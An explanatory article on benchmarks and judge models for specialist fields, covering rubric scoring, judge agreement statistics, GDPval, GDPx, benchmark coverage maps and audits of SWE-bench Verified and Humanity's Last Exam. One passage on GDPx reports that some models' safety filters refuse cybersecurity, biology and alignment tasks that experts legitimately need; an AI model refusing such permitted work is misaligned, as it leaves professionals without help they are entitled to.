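# Benchmarks for language models and judge models in specialist fields

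## What specialist benchmarks and judge models are

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and developers give the same tasks to several models and compare their total scores. Specialist benchmarks take their tasks from fields that require years of training, such as medicine, law, finance, tax and scientific research. A hospital or law firm choosing between models may have little other evidence to use.

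Many of these benchmarks ask for free text, such as advice to a patient or a memo on a contract. No simple program can tell a good memo from a bad one, and expert scoring is slow and expensive, so benchmark developers often use a second language model to score the answers. This is the judge model, also called LLM-as-a-judge, grader or autograder. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 studies that used one in healthcare alone. Judge models make mistakes, so a score on such a benchmark depends on both the quality of the tested model's answers and how well the judge marked them.

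Official guidance on these topics is recent and limited. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Later that year the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers automated scoring in general but excludes tests of whether a system can do specialised work at a professional level.

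### The parts of a benchmark

In an invented medical question, a 70-year-old woman writes that she takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee.

A task is what the model sees together with what it has to do. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a good task as one on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict about an answer. The model receives the task through a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and any tools. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, testers often ask it the same question several times.

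A benchmark also needs a standard of correctness. Suppose two physicians agree that adding ibuprofen to warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, that the patient should not take ibuprofen without asking whoever prescribes her warfarin, and that paracetamol is usually the safer painkiller. They write this up as a reference answer, meaning an answer that counts as correct on the benchmark. Anthropic recommends having one for every task, since it proves that the task can be solved and that the scoring works.

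The scoring rule turns the standard into points. Here it could be a rubric, a checklist written for this one question: five points for warning her not to take ibuprofen because of the risk of bleeding, three for suggesting paracetamol, two for naming signs of bleeding such as black stools, and minus five for telling her to stop taking warfarin. An answer needs seven points to pass. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians. Another kind of scoring rule is the pairwise comparison, in which a judge decides which of two answers is better. In GDPval, also from OpenAI, experts compare a model's work with a professional's in this way.

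Someone or something then has to apply the rule. If the right answer were a number, a few lines of code could do it. Anthropic describes such code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but liable to fail a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. A judge model can handle free wording, but it costs more than code, its verdicts can change between runs, and they need to be checked against human verdicts.

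One model might explain that the two drugs interact, but add that a few days of ibuprofen will be fine if she takes it with food, and that paracetamol works too. A physician gives this answer three points and fails it because it tells her she can take the dangerous combination. A poor judge model detects the mention of the interaction, awards five points for the warning and three for paracetamol, and passes the answer.

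The last step is to calculate a summary score, which might be the share of 100 such questions that the model passed, or its average points. The warfarin answer counts for one percent of that score, and people who see only the score on a leaderboard can't see the answer.

### Accuracy and judgement

The question about ibuprofen mostly tests accuracy, because one can check the answer against any drug reference.

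Another patient with knee pain has already had one stomach bleed, lives alone, is in too much pain to reach the shops, and cannot see the specialist for four months. Which painkiller is worth its risk, and how soon should someone examine her? Answering these questions takes judgement, which means deciding what matters, what to do, or which option is better. Two good physicians might give different but defensible answers. The same distinction applies in law. Giving the date on which a client loses the right to sue is a matter of accuracy, while advising the client whether to accept a settlement offer takes judgement.

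A model can get its facts right and still give poor advice. For example, an answer about knee pain might list ten true facts but put the bleeding risk ninth. Li and colleagues argue that anyone assessing a clinical text has to check whether it is complete, suits the context, and is safe for its intended use, as well as whether its facts are correct.

Benchmarks still lean towards accuracy because it is easier to score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate scoring puts pressure on testers to test what a machine can mark instead of what they wanted to know. The two-expert test of a good task can have a similar effect because, if applied strictly, it excludes questions on which competent people differ. In law and medicine, those are often the questions that clients and patients most need help with.

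### From multiple choice to judge models

The early large benchmarks avoided the scoring problem by using the format of exams. The best known is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including professional law and professional medicine. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a "no salesmen" sign, drives towards a hermit's house and sets off an explosive charge buried in the driveway. The model has to pick the correct one of four statements about whether he can recover damages. A program compares the chosen letter with the key, so no one has to read a written answer. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the format for that reason, calling generated text "notoriously difficult to evaluate".

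The strongest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%, where guessing gives 25%. The researchers estimated expert level at about 89.8%, based partly on real exam results and partly on what they called an educated guess. By mid-2024 several leading models scored around 88%, and the benchmark had largely stopped distinguishing between them, a condition known as saturation. The multiple-choice format was also a weakness for specialist purposes, however well models scored, because clients' questions don't come with four options, one of them correct.

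So benchmarks moved to open-ended answers, and scoring became hard again. Older automatic measures counted the words an answer shared with a reference text. Li and colleagues object that these measure similarity of wording, not medical correctness. "She can take ibuprofen" and "she cannot take ibuprofen" share nearly every word but have opposite meanings.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to make judge models respectable. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on general topics such as writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Six models answered the questions, then 58 people and several judge models compared the answers in pairs and said which was better. GPT-4, the best judge at the time, agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude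 ties, and they fall to 66% and 63% when ties are counted.

People still quote "over 80% agreement, as good as humans" in support of judge models generally. For specialist work that is a mistake, for several reasons:

- The votes recorded preferences between chat answers. They were also fairly soft preferences: when labellers had disagreed with GPT-4 and then saw its verdict, they were willing to change their own in 34% of cases.
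- The labellers were mostly graduate students, whom the study counted as experts because they were more skilled than the average crowd worker. That is a reasonable panel for a travel blog post, and the wrong one for warfarin.
- The six models ranged from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy. Agreement was near 100% for the most unequal pairs of models and about 70% for the closest. Anyone choosing between today's leading models is usually looking at close pairs.
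- GPT-4 did badly where answers were plainly right or wrong. On ten maths questions, each tried in two orders, it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. Having it work out its own solution first, and then showing it that solution as a reference, cut the failures to 3.

Judge models have improved greatly since then, but the MT-Bench figure has hardly changed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 newer judges on the same kind of comparisons and found agreement of 79% to 85%. A likely reason for the small change is that people's preferences are inconsistent, which limits how often even a better judge can agree with them. Cohen's kappa, a stricter measure, was only 0.38 to 0.51 for those judges. Part of the difference comes from ties, which the agreement figure excludes but the kappa figure apparently includes. The rest comes from a problem with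 raw agreement.

### Measuring the judge

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes testing a model from testing the judge that scores it. A benchmark for testing a model supplies questions, while a judge benchmark also supplies answers to those questions and a trusted label for each answer. An early example of a judge benchmark is *JudgeBench* (2024), on which a judge built on GPT-4o got about 57% right, little better than random guessing.

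In specialist fields, the trusted label usually comes from a qualified person. Suppose experts have marked 100 answers to questions like the one about warfarin, and a judge model then marks the same answers.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| **Judge fails** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match, which here is 76 plus 8, or 84%. This is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the experts 80% of the time.

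Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, pₑ, given how often each of them passes an answer:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The experts pass 80% of answers and the judge passes 88%. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass an answer 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% of the time and both would fail it 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% of the time, so chance agreement is 72.8%. With observed agreement of 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), or about 0.41. Perfect agreement would give 1, and the judge that passes everything gets 0.

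Researchers often describe kappa values in words. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tested judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis, calls a kappa of 0.56 "moderate" and values of 0.68 and 0.75 "substantial". On the usual version of that scale, "moderate" starts at 0.41, which is generous, since a judge with that kappa let through 12 of 20 bad answers.

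To see that failure one has to split the table by column. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the judge passes: 76 of 80, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that it fails: 8 of 20, or 0.40. This judge is very good at recognising good work and worse than a coin at catching bad work. Youden's J puts the two together as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.35. A judge that guesses gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. (Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, carries the same information on a different scale.)

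Collot and colleagues show that the gap a judge reports between two models equals the true gap multiplied by J. If experts would pass 80% of one model's answers and 60% of another's, the judge in the table would report 88% and 81%. The gap falls from 20 points to 7, which is small enough to be hard to distinguish from noise on a short benchmark. The same arithmetic can be reversed to correct scores. The result assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for both models, which would not hold for a judge that favours its own maker's models.

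Another reason to prefer J is that agreement and kappa both depend on the proportion of good answers in the set. On 50 good answers and 50 bad ones, the same judge's agreement drops to 67.5% and its kappa to 0.35. On 95 good and 5 bad, its agreement rises to 92% while its kappa falls to 0.30. J stays at 0.35 throughout. Collot and colleagues would stop using kappa to choose judges because they consider a correction for chance irrelevant when the correct labels are known.

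That last condition is hard to meet in medicine or law, where the "truth" is often one specialist's opinion and a second might disagree. Kappa remains a sensible way to measure how far two experts agree. One weakness of J is that it treats both kinds of error as equally bad, when passing the dangerous ibuprofen answer is surely worse than failing a sound one. Reports should therefore give sensitivity and specificity separately, whichever single number they lead with.

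Real judges can be too strict, whereas the invented one was too lenient and turned an 80 into an 88. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, two of the researchers marked GPT-4o's answers against official ones and compared their verdicts with a judge model's. The verdicts agreed on 88.3% of answers, only about four points more than in the invented example. The judge wrongly passed 0.9% of all answers and wrongly failed 10.8%, often because a correct answer was short on detail. Those figures give a sensitivity of 0.85, a specificity of 0.97 and a J of 0.82. The judge gave GPT-4o a score of 62%, while the human markers gave it 72%.

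## Choosing and writing the tasks

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 22 tasks for lawyers, including drafting wills and contracts, predicting how cases will turn out, presenting evidence in court and supervising legal assistants. Drafting is easy to turn into a benchmark task, because the test writer can give the model some documents and ask for a contract. Presenting evidence in court is much harder to test, so a legal benchmark will tend to contain a lot of drafting and very little advocacy.

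A benchmark is a sample of a profession's work, and its score reflects that work only as well as the sample represents it. Pollsters can sample from a list of voters, but nobody has a list of everything lawyers do in a year. O*NET, which describes each task in a sentence, is about the closest substitute.

### How researchers usually choose tasks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines 445 published benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure.

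They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened those for papers that introduced a benchmark of language models' abilities, which left 522. Then 29 reviewers checked these by hand, kept 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. On 46 papers that two people reviewed independently, agreement averaged 0.52 on a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa, so the percentages below are approximate.

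About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about four papers in ten had a widely accepted definition. "Legal reasoning" or "clinical judgement" would be easy to leave vague in the same way.

The papers chose their tasks in four ways, and many combined several:

- Targeted sampling, in which the designers map out a range of tasks and deliberately pick some from each part of it (55.2% of papers, at least in part).
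- Criterion sampling, in which they filter a larger collection by a rule, such as keeping only recent articles (46.2%).
- Random sampling from a defined range of tasks (17.1%, and only 7.0% used nothing else).
- Convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is at hand. For 12.3% of papers this was the only method. A further group used it in part, though the paper is unclear about how large that group is.

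Convenience sampling is a problem because somebody else selected the material for another purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these questions doesn't predict how well it will handle awkward numbers. Licensing exams in medicine and law probably have a similar bias, since examiners need questions with one defensible answer. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

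Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead reflects a better model or a lucky sample of questions.

The review ends with eight recommendations, each with a checklist, and several concern the tasks. Designers should define the ability precisely, say which parts of it they have left out, and measure its components separately. They should choose items that represent the whole range of tasks, check each item's quality, and include reworded versions, because small changes of wording can cause models to make mistakes. If they reuse an older dataset, they should say so and report how results on the new version compare with those on the old one.

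The checklist also includes controlling for unrelated skills that affect the score, which is easy to get wrong even in a careful test. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs a legal benchmark in which the model has to produce documents such as memos and contract revisions. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a document with a slightly wrong filename counts as missing. The score therefore depends partly on naming files correctly, which a law firm might want from an assistant but would not consider a legal skill.

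These figures cover academic papers on all kinds of subjects, up to 2024. The specialist benchmarks that developers now quote most come from companies that can pay professionals to write tasks, and these companies usually sample more deliberately.

### How OpenAI built GDPval

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, is the best-known attempt to sample professional work systematically. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they built it:

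1. They took the nine sectors that each made up more than 5% of US GDP.
2. Within each sector they picked the occupations with the highest total pay, usually five, provided that the work was mostly digital. To decide this, GPT-4o labelled every O*NET task in an occupation as digital or not. The researchers weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its work was digital. This gave 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.
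3. They recruited people from those occupations to write the tasks. Everyone needed at least four years' experience and had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The average was 14 years.
4. Each expert wrote requests based on real work, usually with files attached, and supplied a finished piece of work for each one. At 30 tasks per occupation, the full set has 1,320.
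5. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times, and five times on average, with the task going back for revision between reviews.

The tasks can be very detailed. In one for audio and video technicians, the model acts as the technician for a touring band and has to draw a one-page stage plan. The instructions specify which of the five musicians sing and which use in-ear monitors, the angle of the drummer's loudspeaker, and the direction in which to number the speakers.

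Under the 60% rule, GDPval includes occupations in which up to two-fifths of the work may happen away from a computer, but it tests none of that work. It excludes occupations that fall just below the threshold. A high score for an occupation therefore applies only to its desk work, which may be most of the job or not much more than half.

Grading works by blind comparison. An expert from the same occupation receives the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by the human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so OpenAI graded only a "gold" subset of 220 tasks, which it also made public.

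Each occupation has five tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each attempt, so each model got nine comparisons per task. This evens out differences between graders and between runs, but it doesn't make up for the small number of tasks. Their chart of results by occupation shows how models did on five pieces of legal work, or five pieces of nursing work, and a different five could have produced different results.

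The blinding was imperfect too. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The researchers left these clues in because removing them would have altered the work.

### The automated grader

OpenAI also trained a judge model to make the same comparisons more cheaply. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

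Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only 5% below the human level, which is true but makes the grader look better than it is. If ties are rare, two graders choosing at random would agree about half the time. On that assumption, the experts were 21 points better than chance and the judge model was 16 points better, or about three-quarters of the experts' margin. The agreement rate also doesn't show the direction of the errors. More comparisons can average out random errors, but they won't correct the wrong rankings produced by a judge that consistently favors a certain style.

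The 71% matters at least as much, because it means that experienced people in the same occupation, looking at the same two documents, disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Some of that is presumably carelessness, and some is legitimate difference of opinion about work that involves judgement. In a separate check, new experts looked at cases in which GPT-5 had lost to the human, and about 23% of the time they rated GPT-5's work as better. A plain win rate counts all of these losses equally, although the experts' ratings of them varied widely. Most often they called GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker. Roughly 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a label that covered errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

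OpenAI itself recommends human experts over its grader and doesn't offer automated results for every task in the gold subset.

### Where GDPval scores stand now

In the original 2025 test, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate.

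That result is now out of date. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9% wins or ties against professionals for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. By July the company had switched measures, and the results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives scores on GDPval-AA instead of a win rate against professionals.

GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. It uses the 220 public tasks and gives models a web browser and a computer to work on. Three judge models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, compare the results, with one judge deciding each comparison. Each model gets an Elo rating, as in chess, based on its wins and losses against the others. The gap between two ratings corresponds to an expected win rate.

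The version of the benchmark that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in June fixed human performance at 1000. Claude Fable 5 led with 1818, and GPT-5.5 scored 1531. On the usual Elo formula, GPT-5.5's 531-point lead over humans implies that it would win about 96% of the time. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark was only 84.9%, even though it counted every tie as a success. Differences in tools, settings and judges may all have contributed to the gap.

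The current version, 2.1, sets one DeepSeek model at 1600 and rates everything else relative to it, so its ratings can't be compared with those on the earlier scale, which set people at 1000. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points, and the ranges of the top six entries overlap, so their order means little.

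Artificial Analysis has dropped GDPval-AA from its main index, where it had the largest weight in June. One result from September suggests that scores on the test depend on something besides general ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA, although it did better on tests of business software and long documents. It also took far fewer steps per task, 24 compared with 45. Perhaps it spent less time polishing its documents, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell.

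### What GDPval leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval excludes physical work and a good deal of office work. It leaves out any task that needs extensive tacit knowledge (what an experienced person knows but has never written down), personal data, a company's own software, or communication with other people. Each task is also limited to one request and one result.

GDPval excludes the work of gathering information for a task, which is the difficult part for many professionals. An accountant may spend a week finding out which figures a client really has, then an hour on the spreadsheet. In GDPval, somebody has already found those figures and put them in the prompt.

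To test how much the detail in the prompts helps, the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a number in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the short versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used one model and an early version of the tasks, so we can infer little about the models of late 2026 from the size of the drop. The published scores come from the long prompts, though the short ones are closer to what a busy manager would write.

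The choice of task writers also narrows the sample. GDPval's experts previously worked at employers including Goldman Sachs, Massachusetts General Hospital and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and according to the research group Epoch AI, the people who wrote them had five to ten years' experience at top-tier firms. Such experts can write demanding, realistic tasks and notice errors that an amateur would miss, but they are less likely to write about the divorces, small-business tax returns and housing disputes that make up the everyday work of an ordinary practice.

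### How much work the benchmarks cover

GDPval's designers started with the economy and derived tasks from it. In October 2026, Mercor instead started with 29 existing benchmarks and examined which jobs they cover. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that the benchmarks cover 208 of the 923 occupations in O*NET (23%) and 924 of its 18,797 tasks (5%).

A language model reads each benchmark prompt and tags it with every O*NET task that it seems to match. A task counts as covered once at least five prompts have its tag, and an occupation counts as covered once at least one of its tasks does. For example, a prompt that asks for a memo on whether a client should sue might match three of the lawyers' tasks: advising clients, interpreting laws and predicting the outcome of cases. Five such prompts would be enough for all three tasks, and therefore lawyers as an occupation, to count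 as covered.

The rule can count an occupation as covered even when most of its tasks are not. O*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation, and the covered occupations have on average between four and five covered tasks each. A benchmark can also have five prompts for a task without sampling it well. For example, five memos about sales contracts would provide little evidence of how well a model advises on employment law.

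Coverage varies greatly between fields:

| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Six of the 22 job families have no covered occupation. Tasks were more likely to be covered if AI could plausibly help with them and if the occupation's total pay was high. For example, lawyers' tasks have plenty of prompts, but those of legal secretaries and court clerks have almost none, even though AI could affect all three occupations about equally.

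Mercor also estimates that 90% of American working hours go on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. This is its least certain figure, because it depends on a language model's estimates of how long people spend on each task, as well as on the choice of 29 benchmarks. Mercor calls the results provisional and says that an incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is.

Mercor chose benchmarks in which the model does a piece of work, and excluded those in which it answers questions or gives advice. It preferred benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered, and limited the number per job family. HealthBench consists of conversations, so it seems to fail Mercor's first criterion. The low figure for healthcare therefore comes partly from Mercor's definition of a relevant benchmark and partly from the hands-on nature of the work. The map is good evidence that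 benchmark developers have concentrated on a few well-paid professions, but weaker evidence of the exact size of the gap.

### The case for testing fewer fields

One response to the map is to write benchmarks for the missing occupations. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues for nearly the opposite in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). It expects the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can use the most capable models profitably. If so, it says, selecting fields by share of GDP or from O*NET is a mistake for anyone who wants to track the best models.

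Kan and colleagues' benchmark, GDPx, covers 11 fields: chip design, hardware design, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, quantitative trading, law, software engineering, AI alignment and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI). It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Kan and colleagues also consider GDPval out of date because its tasks date from when models rarely worked as agents.

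GDPx's 206 tasks, written with 14 specialised data companies, are very hard. At launch on 1 November the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Later that month Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reported 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. They add that many everyday tasks already don't justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2, so there is little point in measuring it on them.

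The argument is reasonable for their stated purpose. A saturated benchmark can't rank the best models, and spreading 206 tasks over 44 occupations would leave fewer than five for each. But the premise about revenue is a forecast, and someone choosing a model for a particular job has a different purpose. A county government learns nothing about its own work from GDPx. A law firm learned little at launch, because nearly every model scored zero on the legal and finance tasks. Kan and colleagues have since published a second ranking that gives partial credit in those two fields.

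The zeros also show the effect of choosing tasks for their difficulty. Opus 5.5 scored 12% on GDPx but leads GDPval-AA. Both results can be correct, because GDPx contains work that the best models usually fail, while GDPval-AA contains work that professionals considered typical. Neither result measures the share of a lawyer's weekly work that the model could handle. To estimate that, a designer would need to sample tasks, including easy ones, according to how often lawyers do them. Mercor's preference for benchmarks that models haven't mastered, and the general habit of retiring a benchmark once models do well on it, favor harder tasks over such a representative sample.

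GDPx also has difficulty measuring only one thing. In cybersecurity, biology and alignment, some models' safety filters block the task, which lowers their scores. Gemini 4 Carbon came top in biology at launch, and Kan and colleagues think weaker filters were the likely reason. A refusal is a real failure for a biologist who needs an answer, but it makes the score a misleading measure of what the model knows about biology. Kan and colleagues therefore also publish a ranking that leaves out those three fields.

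Broad benchmarks need not follow GDP so closely. Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI now quotes alongside GDPval-AA, covers 55 fields, though Kan and colleagues object to its selection too. A benchmark can also avoid having to weigh professions against each other by covering only one, as DAYJOB: Tax does.

### Who writes the benchmarks

Most of the benchmarks in this section come from companies with a commercial interest in AI. OpenAI built GDPval and HealthBench and sells models that are tested on them. The tests that Artificial Analysis runs include a legal benchmark from Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, and a coding benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Other benchmarks come from suppliers of training data, such as Surge AI. Mercor's business is connecting professionals with AI developers, and its APEX benchmarks measure how well those developers' models perform.

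This is partly because expert tasks are expensive and these companies already have the experts. University researchers would struggle to pay for 1,320 tasks with five expert reviews each. Kan and colleagues credit much of the past year's improvement in specialist benchmarks to start-ups that build training environments, the automatically scored practice tasks that developers use to train models.

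A benchmark publisher's incentives depend on what it sells. A company that sells models gains from tasks that suit its models, and from high scores generally. GDPval is a mild counterexample, since OpenAI published a result in which a competitor came first. A company that sells training data gains when models fail, because a low score on realistic legal work, for example, helps it sell more legal data. It may also sell developers practice tasks written by the same people, and in the same style, as the benchmark. Scores could then rise faster than the models' ability in the profession as a whole, even if no test questions leaked.

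The tasks may still be good. Outsiders can check the public ones, but private ones are harder to assess. Mercor requires benchmarks on its map to have at least 25 public tasks but exempts its own, because it can read the hidden prompts.

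## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

Even a well-chosen task produces a misleading score if the benchmark marks good answers wrong. Someone has to decide what counts as correct before scoring starts, and that decision can go wrong in several ways.

### Where the standard comes from

The firmest standard is a result that a program can check. In software, the program runs tests on the model's code. Medicine has a few similar checks. *PhysicianBench* (2026) gives an AI agent 100 tasks in electronic health records, each reviewed in several rounds by a panel of 11 physicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the scoring as 670 checkpoints that combine automatic checks of the patient's record with rubrics for reasoning and documentation. A program can confirm that the agent ordered a blood test, but someone had to decide beforehand that the patient needed it. If another test would have worked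 as well, the check may mark a good answer wrong.

Official answer keys come from exam boards, government agencies or whoever wrote the question. They are easy to apply and look authoritative. But the key may contain a mistake, the law may have changed since it was written, or the answer may be correct only under an assumption the question leaves out.

When a question has no answer key, benchmark designers often ask several experts and use the answer they agree on. However, experts with the same training can make the same mistake. Agreement is also easier to reach in a small group, so agreement between two physicians about combining ibuprofen and warfarin is weaker evidence than agreement among ten.

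Some benchmarks could judge answers by a later outcome, such as how the court ruled or whether the patient got better. This avoids relying on anyone's opinion of the answer, but luck can make bad advice look good. A woman on warfarin might take ibuprofen for a week and come to no harm, but the advice to take it would still have been bad. Luck averages out over thousands of cases, but outcomes can take years to arrive, and they don't show what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

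A designer can also build answers that differ in quality, as in JudgmentBench. For example, the designer could delete the warning about bleeding from one copy of the reference answer on warfarin and put a wrong dose into another. The designer then knows which version is best without asking anyone. Such answers are more useful for testing judges than for testing models. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than those models make themselves.

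### An audit of software tests

Correct answers should be easy to identify in software, since code either works or doesn't. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 public Python projects. Each problem is a real bug report or feature request that the project's developers have since resolved. The model is given the report and the old code, and has to write a change. It isn't shown the tests, which come from the developers' own fix. Some tests check that the problem is gone, and the rest check that nothing else has broken.

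OpenAI found early on that some of these tests were unfair. In 2024 it had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers of leading models used it as a standard coding benchmark for the next year and a half. The best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark.

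OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the audit. The auditors took the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one separately, and another team checked every fault they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems:

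- About 49 had tests that were too narrow, meaning that they demanded one particular way of writing the solution. In one, the tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails.
- About 26 had tests that were too wide. In one, the developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.
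- About 7 had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that were audited, though people sometimes quote it for the whole benchmark. The 82 problems found to be flawed are about 16% of all 500, and the true share is at least that high because nobody audited the other 362. The auditors looked only at problems that a model kept failing, so they could find tests that reject correct code but were unlikely to find tests that accept incorrect code.

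Even 16% matters when scores are this high. A model that solved every other problem and none of the 82 would score 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible, and that it found signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. A model could therefore gain its last few points by reproducing developers' code it saw in training.

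OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. It switched to SWE-bench Pro, which it says is imperfect but less affected by leaked solutions. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". The audit is more persuasive because OpenAI was criticising its own dataset. It also shows how much work checking takes. Three reviewers per problem had not been enough the first time, and the second attempt needed at least 828 separate reviews to cover about a quarter of the benchmark.

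### Audits of an exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. The question writers supplied the answer key, and reviewers did not have to check a question's full solution if this would take more than five minutes. The designers wanted questions that the leading models of the time would fail.

Together these rules let errors through. Suppose that writers submit 1,000 questions, that 50 of them have a wrong key, and that models can answer 80% of the sound ones. If the designers keep only the questions that models "fail", they keep 190 of the 950 sound questions. They also keep practically all of the 50 bad ones, since a model that answers correctly won't match a wrong key. The error rate has gone from 5% to 21% without anyone making a further mistake. (These figures are invented, but any benchmark that selects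 for failure has this problem to some degree.)

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The auditors used an AI agent that searches the scientific literature, along with independent subject experts, according to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers, supported about 50%, and left about 20% open to interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the contradicted share more exactly as 29%, which would be about 93 questions. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

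Phan and colleagues published a lower estimate. In their own review, experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall and 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The latter figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from different thresholds for calling an answer wrong. Even 15.4% is large for a benchmark on which developers compete over a few points.

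In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, checked the whole exam. They had outside experts judge each question and answer, and ran several leading models eight times on each question to see whether they reached the official answer. The team's own experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged. Where they thought they could repair a question without changing what it tested, two expert teams separately proposed corrections, which produced 1,143 revised questions. They could not settle the other 689, which they published with a note on what kind of specialist might be able to.

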